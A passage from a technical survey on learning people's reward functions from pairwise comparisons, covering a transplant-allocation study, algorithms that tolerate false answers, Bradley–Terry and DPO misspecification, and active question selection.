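It also applies to many questions. If the random pairs were spread evenly over profiles of length one, roughly half of them would differ by less than 0.1 under weights as uneven as the participants'. Either answer to such a pair counts as correct, so someone tossing a coin would score about 75 per cent. The 91.2 per cent should therefore be compared with about 75 per cent, and the 80.0 per cent with 50 per cent.

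The survey had certified everyone's weights to within 0.05. If the certificates were right, only a few per cent of random pairs would come out wrong, and none by more than 0.08. Two of these profiles are at most 1.41 apart, so an error of 0.05 in the weights can shift the comparison between them by at most 0.07, and the survey allows a further slack of 0.01. Yet 6.4 per cent of the clear preferences contradict the learned utility by more than 0.1. In each of these cases, either the person has no such weights or they gave a wrong answer during the survey or the validation. The certificate is compatible with this much disagreement because it only measures how small the set of candidates is after the cuts and deletions, which shrink the set whoever is answering.

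### Slips or another kind of utility

Ordinary inconsistency could account for most of the gap. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave more than 400 people the same kidney-allocation comparisons repeatedly over three to five sessions. People departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, in line with the smaller study by Boerstler and colleagues. They did so most often when several features favoured different patients. The heart-transplant questions have six measures to weigh. If participants had true weights and the learner had found them, but participants answered one question in five against those weights, agreement would be the 80 per cent observed.

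A threshold or a tally could produce the same figure. Most disagreements fall within the tolerance, but that does not show what caused them, because people slip most on close questions and a weighted sum that roughly approximates a curved utility also goes wrong mainly there. Participants answered each validation question only once, so nobody can estimate how often these 26 people would have contradicted themselves and subtract that from the total. Ten questions are also too few to judge one participant. Someone whose weights predict 80 per cent of their choices overall will match six or fewer out of ten about 12 per cent of the time.

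Repeated questions would help only partly. In the repeated kidney comparisons, some people's answers and fitted weights both shifted between sessions. Models trained on each person's choices had a prediction error 16 percentage points higher for these people than for people whose answers and weights were both stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed, and that researchers need to ask for reasons.

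A change of mind during the survey would especially harm this method, because it turns early answers into permanent cuts. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose moral preferences switched to new weights partway through. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, adaptive question selection often did no better after the switch than random selection, because it depended on the earlier answers.

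### Language models as rivals

Zilberstein and colleagues also support the weighted sum by comparing it with language models. Participants could explain their answers in writing, and 13 did so at least once. Three language models (GPT-5.4 mini, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and GPT-6 Luna) predicted each person's validation answers from their survey answers and explanations. The language models could infer thresholds or strict priorities, but the learned weights predicted these 13 people's answers more accurately, at 82.3 per cent compared with 79.2 per cent for the best language model.

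The two methods got 107 and 103 of the 130 answers right. If they had differed on only 20 answers, a split of 12 to 8 would produce this gap, and chance alone would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The 79.2 per cent also comes from a version that was given the learned weights and their prediction. Without them, the best model got 73.1 per cent, a clearer gap of 12 answers below the 107.

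So these models, prompted in this way, did not find anything in the explanations that improved on the weights. This is useful to anyone considering replacing the survey with a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about whether people use weighted sums, because a language model can fail to predict a nonlinear utility that a person really has. And if most of the remaining wrong predictions are due to respondents' slips, even a perfect account of a person's values would do little better than 82 per cent. A stronger alternative to the weighted sum would be a model with a few specific departures from it, fitted to the same answers. Cousins and colleagues built models of this kind for kidney allocation, with a learned editing rule for each feature, and report that these models match or surpass the accuracy of earlier ones.

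### The policy's score

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximize the resulting utility, using transplant records from January to March 2019. On the records for April to December, the policy scored 0.441, which is 95 per cent of the 0.466 possible with perfect foresight. The current US policy scored 0.308. All three scores are calculated with the learned utility, so they don't measure how well the weights match anyone's values.

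The percentage also depends on the zero point of the utility scales, which is set by convention because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. The new policy closes 84 per cent of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight, and this figure doesn't depend on the zero point.

The conclusion that the new policy improves on the current one depends less on the weights being right. The new policy does better on five of the six measures, raising the life years gained per heart from 4.53 to 10.10, and worse only on distance, with hearts travelling 731 miles instead of 610. Anyone who values improvement on those five measures and does not mind the extra distance should prefer the new policy, even if they don't judge policies by a weighted sum of the measures.

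The weights matter more when the new policy is compared with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain. That rule uses no survey and scores 0.430. The new policy gains about 0.1 fewer life years per heart than the rule does, but it raises the transplant rate for patients from poor areas from 60.8 to 66.2 per cent.

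## Methods that tolerate a limited number of contradictory answers

Most of the cuts described so far are permanent, so a single wrong answer can remove the true weights. To guard against this, a learner can count the answers that each candidate reward contradicts and discard a reward only when its count exceeds a budget, set to the number of wrong answers expected from the person. If the person makes no more mistakes than that, the true reward always survives, because it contradicts only the mistaken answers.

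### Three answers, one of them false

Suppose again that the letting site scores flats on space and quiet, and that a tenant's reward really is a weighted sum of the two, with weight w = 0.3 on space. The site offers swaps to test whether w is above 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375. The tenant truthfully answers no to the first and yes to the second, then answers yes to the third by mistake.

| Range of w | Answers it contradicts |
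|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | second and third |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | third |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 to 1 | first |

Ordinary bisection keeps only the range from 0.375 to 0.5, which excludes the true weight. Later truthful answers all shrink the interval towards 0.375, and no contradiction ever appears.

With a budget of one contradictory answer, the site discards only the weights below 0.25. It keeps three quarters of the range instead of one eighth, so it has more left to search, but it can recover. It asks about 0.375 twice more, and the tenant truthfully refuses both times. Every weight above 0.375 now contradicts at least two answers, which leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.375. Every weight in that range contradicts the tenant's third answer, so the budget is used up. If the budget was right, all later answers will be true and the site can return to plain bisection.

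Stanisław Ulam posed the same problem as a guessing game, in which a questioner must find a number between one and a million by asking yes-or-no questions, and the other player may lie once. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, analyse the game by tracking how many numbers fit every answer and how many fit all but one. Twenty questions are enough without lies, and Pelc proved that one possible lie raises this to 25. Twenty-four are too few because the other player can lie at any one of the 24 questions or not at all, so each number can produce 25 different sequences of answers. A million numbers therefore need 25 million sequences, but 24 yes-or-no answers allow only about 16.8 million.

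A learner that chooses its own questions therefore needs relatively few extra questions to tolerate a small number of false answers. In the earlier example with six weights, forty questions, each cutting through the centre of gravity, were enough to reach the minimum volume. A survey that allows for one false answer can repeat each question until it gets the same answer twice, which takes at most 81 questions in total.

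### Voting on a batch of answers

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, use the same idea to learn rewards that a neural network computes. The person compares two short clips of a robot moving. Each network has more than 131,000 adjustable numbers, and an answer no longer cuts the space of candidates along a flat boundary, so the learner cannot compute a centre. It works with a sample of 16 networks instead, and repeats three steps:

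1. Find 16 networks that have passed every earlier batch of answers.
2. Choose ten pairs of clips on which at least five of the 16 disagree with the rest, and ask the person about each pair.
3. Count how many of the ten answers each candidate reward agrees with, and discard the candidates that agree with too few.

If a candidate reward has to agree with all ten answers in a batch, one false answer removes the true reward from that version space and every later one. Xie and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The true reward disagrees with the false answer by definition, so it fails the batch, and it cannot return because later version spaces are subsets of earlier ones.

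Their remedy is a tolerance γ, the largest share of false answers expected in any batch. A reward now stays if it agrees with at least (1 − γ)N, rounded down, of the N answers. With ten answers and γ = 0.2, it must agree with at least eight. By a second lemma, the true reward then stays if no batch contains more false answers than γ allows.

The budget applies to each batch separately, so a reward that contradicts two answers in every batch is never eliminated, while one that contradicts three in a single batch is eliminated immediately. If a person errs independently on 20 per cent of questions, about 32 per cent of ten-question batches will contain three or more errors, and the true reward has only a 2 per cent chance of surviving ten batches. In one task, the learner asked 80 batches of questions. To have a more than 90 per cent chance of keeping the true reward through all 80, it would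 have to allow six errors per batch, and it would then also keep rewards that contradict most of a batch.

Xie and colleagues prove a query bound for the version without tolerance. It concerns prediction, so the error ε is the probability that a surviving reward and the person disagree about a random pair. To bring this error down to ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of questions of order

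ζ·(d·log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ))·log(1/ε).

In this formula, d is the VC dimension, the largest number of pairs that rewards in the class can label in every possible way. The disagreement coefficient, ζ, measures how quickly the share of disputed pairs grows as the set of candidates widens around the true reward. In the proof, each batch is large enough to halve the share of pairs on which the surviving rewards disagree, so the number of batches grows only with log(1/ε).

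The bound assumes that every answer is true, that the true reward is in the class and that d is finite. The proof uses the second assumption when it treats undisputed pairs as settled, because if the true reward is outside the class, the surviving rewards can all agree on a wrong answer. For networks of this size, d is probably so large that the formula gives little information about a run of a thousand questions. Xie and colleagues give no bound for γ above zero, though they expect more tolerance to require more questions.

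The experiments used simulated robots and replaced the person with a program that ranked clips by a known reward and flipped a fixed share of its answers in each batch. The baseline adapts PEBBLE, an earlier method that fits a probability model to all the answers. The table gives average scores over five runs, calculated with the true reward.

| Task | Planning with the true reward | No false answers: baseline | No false answers: batch cutting | 30% false: baseline | 30% false: batch cutting |
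|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Two-legged walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With truthful answers, the two methods performed similarly on the first two tasks. With 30 per cent false answers, batch cutting reached 75 per cent of the true reward's score on the cart-pole task, against 29 per cent for the baseline. Much of this advantage seems to come from the tolerance for false answers, γ. When 20 per cent of answers were false in the walking task, performance fell sharply with γ = 0, while setting γ too high, at 0.3, made little difference.

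However, the test conditions were favourable. The learner's γ was set to the exact share of flipped answers, which nobody would know for a real person, and each batch contained that share, as the lemma requires. The flips were also random, whereas real people make more mistakes on close comparisons. The algorithm's second step often selects close comparisons because it looks for pairs on which the surviving networks disagree.

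The algorithm has no procedure for an empty version space. It finds networks by a gradient search on a smoothed version of the vote count, so some of the 16 may fail the exact count. It deletes those and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the ones that passed. If none pass, there is nothing to copy, and Xie and colleagues do not say what the learner should do. The cause could be too many false answers, a true reward outside the class or a search that missed networks that would have passed, and the failure alone does not distinguish these. Copying can also hide a near failure. If only one network passes, the next round starts with 16 nearly identical networks, and the learner appears to have almost finished.

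### Cuts that combine many answers

A learner that cannot choose its questions has a harder problem. In the setting Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe, a rental platform can only name a price in each round and see whether the customer books. The customer is in effect choosing between the apartment at that price and no apartment. All customers value apartments by the same weighted sum of features, except in C rounds, when they may book or decline for any reason.

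Earlier binary-search methods can fail after a single wrong answer. Suppose all apartments are identical and worth 0.3, but one customer books by mistake at 0.5. From then on, the search tries only prices above 0.5. Every later customer correctly refuses, so the price settles just above 0.5 and the platform never lets another apartment.

To prevent this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues delay each cut until they have enough answers to make it safely. Until then, they keep the version space fixed and set prices that would be exactly right for the weights at its centre. Rewards that contradict at most c answers, where c is the number the method tolerates, form a protected region. The algorithm must then find a flat boundary that passes near the centre and has the whole protected region on one side.

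With two weights, the boundary from one of the answers will eventually do. With three, there are cases in which no single answer supplies a suitable boundary, however many answers the platform collects. The algorithm therefore combines the answers into a cut in a new direction. The proof that such a cut exists has three steps:

- The protected region can have dents and gaps, so the proof fills them in by adding every mixture of protected points. Carathéodory's theorem says that with d weights, each point of the filled-in region is a mixture of at most d + 1 protected points. A mixture contradicts an answer only if at least one of its ingredients does, so no point in the filled-in region contradicts more than c(d + 1) answers.
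- Place 2d landmarks around the centre, a short step in each direction along each axis. Every answer contradicts at least one of them. After 2d(d + 1)c + 1 answers, some landmark has contradicted more than c(d + 1), so it lies outside the filled-in region.
- A flat boundary can separate this landmark from the filled-in region. Since the landmark is close to the centre, the cut removes a good share of the volume, and it removes no protected reward.

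The full algorithm also sets aside directions in which the version space is already thin, as the Projected Volume algorithm does. With six weights and at most one false answer, each cut takes 85 answers, so forty cuts would take 3,400. The survey that could repeat its questions needed 81. Most of the difference comes from not being able to ask the same question twice.

The platform does not know C, so the algorithm runs about log T copies over T rounds, each able to tolerate about log T false answers. Copy j handles a round with probability 2⁻ʲ. Copies that handle few rounds receive few false answers, and their cuts also apply to the copies that handle more rounds, which corrects earlier mistakes in those copies. The total loss is at most of order C·d³ times powers of log T.

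Krishnamurthy and colleagues also analyse gradient descent, which keeps a single guess at the weights instead of a version space. It moves the guess slightly after each answer, in steps that shrink over time. A false answer moves the guess the wrong way but rules nothing out, so later answers can correct it. The total gap between guessed and true values is at most of order √T + C. This guarantee does not extend to revenue, because a price slightly too high loses the whole booking.

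For most purposes gradient descent also has the smaller bound. With six weights, no false answers and constant factors left out, its √T bound stays below the cutting method's until T reaches tens of trillions of rounds.

### Down-weighting, copies and restarts

Later work has greatly reduced the harm done by a false answer. The learner in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) keeps every reward under consideration. It starts with a uniform density over the possible weights and chooses a price y such that the weights valuing the apartment above y + ε/2 have the same total density as those valuing it below y − ε/2. After the answer, it multiplies the density on the side the answer supports by 3/2 and the density on the other side by 1/2, and leaves the density in between unchanged. A reward that contradicts one answer and then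 agrees with two can end up with more density than it started with.

The proof follows the density in a small ball of radius ε/2 around the true weights. A true answer to a price that is wrong by at least ε multiplies this density by 3/2, and a true answer to a closer price never lowers it. A false answer halves it at worst. The density in the ball cannot exceed one, so if L is the number of truthful rounds in which the price was wrong by at least ε,

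(3/2)ᴸ · (1/2)ᶜ · (ε/2)ᵈ ≤ 1,

where the exponent on 1/2 is C, the number of false answers. This assumes that the ball starts wholly inside the region of possible weights, a ball of radius one. With six weights and ε = 0.05, L is at most about 55 + 1.7C. Adding the false rounds themselves gives at most 55 + 2.7C bad prices, so each false answer costs fewer than three, however many weights there are. The drawback is computing time, which grows roughly as Tᵈ.

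Revenue is harder to protect than accuracy because a price set slightly too high loses the booking. In *Robust Contextual Pricing*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2025) run C + 1 copies of an ordinary pricing algorithm and offer the highest price that any copy suggests. Each answer goes to only one copy, so at least one copy never receives a false answer. If the customer books, the platform earns at least as much as that copy's price would have earned. If the customer refuses, the refusal counts against the copy that suggested the price. The algorithm therefore counts refusals per copy instead of contradictions per reward, and it retires a copy once it has more refusals than truthful answers could have produced. Gupta and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can keep the loss to order C + d·log log T, so the effect of false answers is not simply to add C to the best loss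 possible with truthful answers.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) gives a bound with C and T in separate terms, but with log T in place of log log T. In the simplest version, the platform learns whether each price was close to the true value and stores the close ones in 2C + 1 separate sets. When it can predict a range for a new apartment's value from every set, it names the (C + 1)-th highest lower end as the price. At most C sets contain a false answer, so at least one of the C + 1 highest lower ends comes from a clean set, and the price is no higher than the true value. At least one of the C + 1 lowest lower ends also comes from a clean set, so the price is not far below the true value. With ordinary yes-or-no answers, the algorithm needs more sets.

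A learner can also restart when it finds a contradiction. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) study a learner that watches someone choose from changing menus on which one item can be swapped for another, such as "any two of these five". If the person takes i and could have swapped it for j, the learner records an arrow from i to j, meaning that i is worth more. A loop of arrows is a contradiction, so at least one choice since the last restart must have been false. The learner then discards all its arrows and starts again. Each restart requires at least one new false choice, so C false choices cause at most C restarts, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

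In the table, d is the number of weights or items and constant factors are left out.

| Method | What it limits | Bound | Must know C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, combined cuts | wrong prices or lost revenue | C·d³ × powers of log T | no |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, gradient descent | total error in value | √T + C | no |
| Paes Leme and colleagues | prices wrong by ε or more | C + d·log(1/ε) | no |
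| Gupta and colleagues | lost revenue | (C + 1)·d·log log T | yes |
| Castiglioni and Stradi | lost revenue | C·d + d²·log T | yes |
| Oki and Sakaue | value lost by following the learner | (C + 1)·d·log d | no |

Castiglioni and Stradi also have an algorithm that is not given C, but its loss bound has an extra term of order d·log² T. They prove that, even with a single value to find, no algorithm that isn't given C can guarantee, with high probability, a loss of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T.

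### When sincere answers use up the budget

None of these proofs depends on why an answer is false. If the true reward is outside the class, one can take the best reward in the class, count every answer that contradicts it as false, and apply the same theorems. This works well if the person's answers rarely depart from a weighted sum. Suppose a tenant weighs space against quiet but refuses every basement. If basements come up in three questions out of sixty, a budget of three false answers is enough to keep those refusals from distorting the weights that describe the tenant's other choices.

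Most departures from a weighted sum are more widespread than this. If the best reward contradicts a fixed share of the answers, C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the bound is no longer logarithmic. At 10 per cent, the limit of 55 + 2.7C allows about 325 bad prices in the first 1,000 rounds and 27,000 in the first 100,000. Above 37 per cent, the limit exceeds the number of rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their regret also becomes linear in this case, and they leave open how to do nearly as well as the best linear model in hindsight.

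For combined cuts, the number of answers required can grow faster than the number given. Forty cuts with six weights take 40(84c + 1) answers. If c is a fixed share of those answers, the learner can finish only if that share is below one in 3,360. Above that, each additional answer raises the number required by more than one.

Fast learning can be possible even with a constant error rate, as research on Ulam's game shows. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let the answerer lie in up to a fixed share r of all answers. If r is below one third, the questioner can find one number among N with a number of questions proportional to log N, but if r is one third or more, no number of questions is enough. The threshold is one quarter if the liar sees all the questions in advance, and one half if the lies must stay within the share r at every point in the game. Dhagat, Gács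 and Winkler (1992), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, prove that the one-third threshold also holds for questions of the form "is it less than y?", the kind bisection uses. Their strategy takes 8·log₂N/(1 − 3r)² questions. For 64 numbers, that is 98 questions if a tenth of the answers may be lies and 4,800 if three tenths may be.

These theorems count lies among the questions that the learner actually asks. When the person's true reward lies outside the hypothesis class, the share of answers that count as lies depends on which questions those are, and adaptive questioning can raise it. For the tenant who multiplies space by quiet, the best weight, 0.5, mispredicts only one choice in twelve on random pairs of flats. If the site instead offers small swaps, half starting from the roomy flat at (0.8, 0.2) and half from the quiet one at (0.2, 0.8), and draws each test value t at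 random between 0 and 1, the same weight contradicts 30 per cent of the answers.

If the site concentrates on test values between 0.2 and 0.8, where the plausible weights disagree, the tenant refuses every offer from the roomy flat and accepts every offer from the quiet one. When the site makes the same offer from both flats, every possible weight contradicts exactly one of the two answers. The share of contradicted answers is now one half, well above the liar's threshold. After c + 1 such pairs, every weight has contradicted c + 1 answers, which exceeds a budget of c, so the version space is empty.

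Suppose the best reward mispredicts the person's answers to a fraction m of all questions, and the surviving rewards disagree on a fraction p. If all the mispredictions are among the disputed questions, asking only those raises the fraction of answers that contradict the best reward from m to m/p. For example, if m is one twelfth and p is one quarter, the fraction rises to one third. Adaptive questioning therefore raises this fraction when the person departs from the best reward mostly where the surviving rewards disagree. Slips often follow the same pattern, as they did in the kidney-allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues.

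The share of answers that contradict the hypothesis class falls if the true reward departs from the class on questions where the surviving rewards agree. For example, if all the weights a housing site still considers possible favour the same basement flat, the site has no reason to ask about that flat. It then recommends the flat even though the user would refuse it, and the refusal never counts against the budget of contradictory answers.

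Setting the budget as a share of the answers, as batch cutting does, solves only part of the problem. Suppose the site draws t at random, offers swaps from both flats, and discards weights that contradict more than a fixed share of all answers. In the long run, a limit of 35 per cent keeps every weight between 0.15 and 0.85, while a limit of 25 per cent keeps none. A limit works better on random pairs of flats, where 10 per cent would eventually keep 0.5 and discard 0.2, 1/3, 2/3 and 0.8, the four values that bisection converged to. But the site would have to know roughly how wrong its class is and give up adaptive questions.

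Measuring the size of departures instead of counting them helps when they are small but frequent. A second algorithm by Paes Leme and colleagues keeps the total error in value to order C₁ + d·log T, where C₁ adds up how far each customer's value is from the weighted sum. If every value is off by 0.01, every round counts as false under the earlier definition, but C₁ is only 0.01·T, so the average error settles at a small multiple of 0.01.

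*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) takes a similar approach to learning from choices. For n weights and T choices, its bound is of order n·ln T + √(Δ·n·ln T), where Δ is the total value the person loses by choosing options that are not the best under the assumed weights. If the average loss per choice is constant, Δ grows in proportion to T, but the bound grows only as √(T·ln T).

The designer can also widen the class and still allow for false answers. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) lets the value be any function that changes by at most L per unit of its input. With one input, the loss is at most of order L·C·log T. The value need not be a weighted sum, but the one-input bound does not cover a tenant who cares about both space and quiet.

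Measuring the size of departures is also not enough for the tenant who multiplies space by quiet. To this tenant, a flat with all the space and no quiet is worth 0, as is a flat with all the quiet and no space. On a scale from 0 to 1, a weighted sum values the first at w and the second at 1 − w, so for any w its error on at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

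## Probabilistic learners: what they converge to when no reward fits

A learner can treat each answer as limited evidence instead of using it to eliminate hypotheses. Most systems that learn from large sets of human comparisons do this, including those used to train chatbots. They assume that people usually choose the option they like more, but make more mistakes when they like the two options almost equally.

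### How one answer shifts the odds

The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person with reward r prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two options are equally good, the person chooses A with probability one half, and this probability rises smoothly towards one as A's advantage grows. The factor k measures how consistent the person is. At k = 0 they choose at random, and at a very large k they almost always choose the better option.

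Suppose the letting site uses this model for its small swaps, scaled so that a tenant with weight w on space accepts the offer at test value t with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(w − t))). The site starts by treating three candidate weights, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, as equally likely. The tenant then refuses the offer at t = 0.5. The probability of that refusal is 95 per cent if w is 0.2, 50 per cent if it is 0.5 and 5 per cent if it is 0.8. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities and rescaling gives the three candidates probabilities of 64, 33 and 3 per cent.

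The weight 0.8 keeps a small probability, although bisection would have discarded that weight. If the tenant next accepts the offer at t = 0.5 from a different starting flat, the probabilities become about 13, 73 and 13 per cent. The same two answers would have left no weights in a version space.

Soft updates can have worst-case guarantees, as the density updates for pricing do. In *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026), the learner proposes a complete ranking of n items and the person points out a pair in the wrong order. If the true ranking comes from a weighted sum of d features and the person wrongly points out C pairs, the learner needs at most on the order of d²·log n + d·C rounds, and it doesn't have to know C. This guarantee, too, assumes that a true ranking exists.

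### The closest fit over the pairs asked

If no reward in the class gives the right probabilities, the fit settles on a compromise. Suppose a person prefers A to B with probability p, and a candidate reward predicts q. The mismatch on that pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q = p and becomes large when the prediction is confident and wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimizes the average mismatch, with each pair counted as often as it appears in the data. If some reward in the class is right, it has no mismatch on any pair, so it wins whatever the mix of pairs. Otherwise the mix decides which reward wins.

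In this example, the tenant who multiplies space by quiet now sometimes makes mistakes on close offers. From the roomy flat, they accept with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(0.2 − t))). From the quiet flat, the formula is the same, with 0.8 in place of 0.2. The closest fit is the weight at which the site's predicted number of acceptances equals the actual number. The table gives this weight when the site draws t at random between 0 and 1.

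| Questions from the roomy flat | Fitted weight on space | Random pairs of flats ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 75% | 0.35 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 8% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 12% |
| 0% | 0.80 | 18% |

The tenant is the same in every row, so the fitted weight depends on the survey as much as on the tenant. More answers only make the site more certain of the weight in the row that matches its survey. Bisection ruled out 0.5, the best weight for random pairs, but an even split recovers it. However, the site has no reason to aim for an even split, because it ignores the starting flat.

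The compromise can be much worse if the learner never asks about some pairs. The person who compares policies by counting the measures that favour each prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Suppose they choose the policy they prefer nine times in ten. A learner that asks only about the first two pairs can fit both exactly. It then multiplies the odds and predicts that the person will favour the first policy over the third by 81 to 1, when in fact they choose the third nine times in ten. If it asks about all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives every policy the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair.

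Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial answers that no Bradley–Terry reward could produce. They constructed the answers so that they knew the closest fit in advance. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned reward's distance from that fit fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell much less, from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the answers did follow the model, this error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points. A reward estimate that has converged may therefore still predict badly.

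Pukdee and colleagues also trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of chatbot answers, then tested all four models on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82 per cent of the time, the two trained on safety-focused datasets 74 and 75 per cent, and the fourth 78 per cent. They attribute the differences in accuracy partly to how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in the test, and they measured low coverage for both safety datasets. The datasets differ in other ways too, and another reward model supplied the test labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the mix of training pairs.

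### When the mix of pairs reverses a preference

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chatbots, fits the same model without a separate reward function. It adjusts the language model to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Each setting of the language model's parameters implies a reward for every response, proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that response's probability. A language model with a limited number of parameters can imply only some rewards, which form its hypothesis class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the closest of these rewards, again weighted by how often each pair appears.

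Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It cannot make the first response more probable without making the second less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better than the third and raises θ. This lowers the probability of the best response. The implied reward then predicts that people will prefer the second response to the first 12 per cent of the time, when they actually prefer it 73 per cent of the time. The average reward also falls below its level before training.

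If most comparisons are between the first and the second, DPO correctly favours the second but wrongly ranks the third above the first. DPO favours the first response over the best one when comparisons between the first and third exceed about 65 per cent of the data and the other two pairs appear equally often. Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so more answers or more careful ones would not help.

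Their remedy, AuxDPO, widens the class by adding an adjustable number to the reward of each response in the training data. It restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect which policy is best near the starting point. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model answered 39 per cent correctly after AuxDPO, 27 per cent after DPO and 25 per cent before either. This fits their explanation, but the score measures correct answers, not how closely the implied reward matches people's preferences.

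### Choosing questions by likelihood

A learner that picks its own questions determines the mix of pairs it sees, and that mix determines the compromise it will reach. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, propose asking about near-ties. Their learner estimates the difference in reward for each pair, along with a margin of error, and asks about the pair for which the margin minus the absolute estimated difference is largest.

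Suppose the learner estimates one difference as 2.0 ± 1.5 and another as 0.1 ± 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so it already shows which option is better. The second range includes zero, so the learner asks about that pair. Methods that consider only the margin of error would ask about the first. For d unrelated pairs, where one difference is ε and the rest are 1, Zhao and Jun prove that their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² questions, compared with d/ε² for a rule based only on the margin of error, ignoring logarithms. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, those expressions come to 200 and 10,000.

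Zhao and Jun assume that the true reward is in the class. If the true reward lies outside it, asking about near-ties can make an unbalanced survey worse. If the letting site always sets t to its current estimate and asks 75 per cent of its questions from the roomy flat, the fitted weight tends to 0.27, compared with 0.35 when t is random. An acceptance at a near-tie moves the estimate by the same amount whether the tenant's rate of exchange is just above t or far above it. The estimate therefore behaves somewhat like a median and moves towards the flat that comes up more often. The rule also stops asking about a pair once the margin excludes zero, even if the fitted reward ranks that pair wrongly.

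This risk does not always materialize. Zhao and Jun tested their rule for choosing questions on a large set of real comparisons of chatbot responses collected by Anthropic, which a weighted sum of text features may not fit. Their rule led to better predictions of held-out comparisons than choosing questions at random or by four other methods. In simulations in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), misspecification narrowed the gaps between ways of fitting the reward, but adaptive questions kept their advantage over uniformly random ones.

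Good questions help a learner reach the lowest error its reward class allows sooner, but they don't lower that error. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated robot needed 958 random questions to cut its error in predicting preferences to 10 per cent, but only 413 when the questions were near the boundary between preferring one option and the other. Even with these better questions, a weighted-sum reward never got below 10 per cent, while a Gaussian process, which is more flexible, continued to improve.

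Part of the harm comes from overconfidence in each answer, and a designer can reduce it by assuming more noise than people's answers really have. Sloman and colleagues, who showed the weakness of adaptive questions with simulated gamblers, also fitted straight lines to data from a curve. Adaptive questions gave worse predictions than random ones, but the difference disappeared when the learner assumed ten times as much noise. It also disappeared when the learner assumed the extra noise but kept the original questions, so the improvement came almost entirely from the more cautious fit. Assuming more noise had the same benefit with the gamblers, but it also means the learner learns less from each answer.

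An unbalanced set of questions can even help. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits a learner's average squared error into three parts: the error of the best candidate in the class, the distance between the learned candidate and the best one, and a term that depends on whether these two errors have the same sign. If the best candidate overrates a flat by 0.3, the squared error is 0.16 when the learned candidate's rating is another 0.1 higher, but only 0.04 when it is 0.1 lower than the best candidate's. For weighted sums with unrestricted weights, the third term averages to zero over the test cases, so it matters mainly for curved models.

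Tang and colleagues built a selection rule that favours questions that are informative, fairly representative of the test cases, and likely to make the two errors cancel. With misspecified models, its questions led to better predictions than questions chosen at random or only for informativeness in three simulated tasks: fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples. In the last two tasks its questions were the least representative of any method compared, so the balance between informativeness and representativeness is not the only thing that matters. None of the tasks involved preferences, and the designer has to tune the rule without knowing how the class is wrong.

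### A robot that discounts what it cannot explain

Bobu and colleagues treat a low consistency factor as a warning that no reward in the class fits. They model a person guiding a robot's arm as choosing a motion x with probability proportional to e^(−β·C(x)), where the cost C is a weighted sum of features and β corresponds to k above. Most learners fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it along with the weights, and they call the estimate situational confidence. The estimate is high for weights that explain the motion well. If every set of weights makes the motion look nearly random, the estimate is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask what the person wants or ignore the input.

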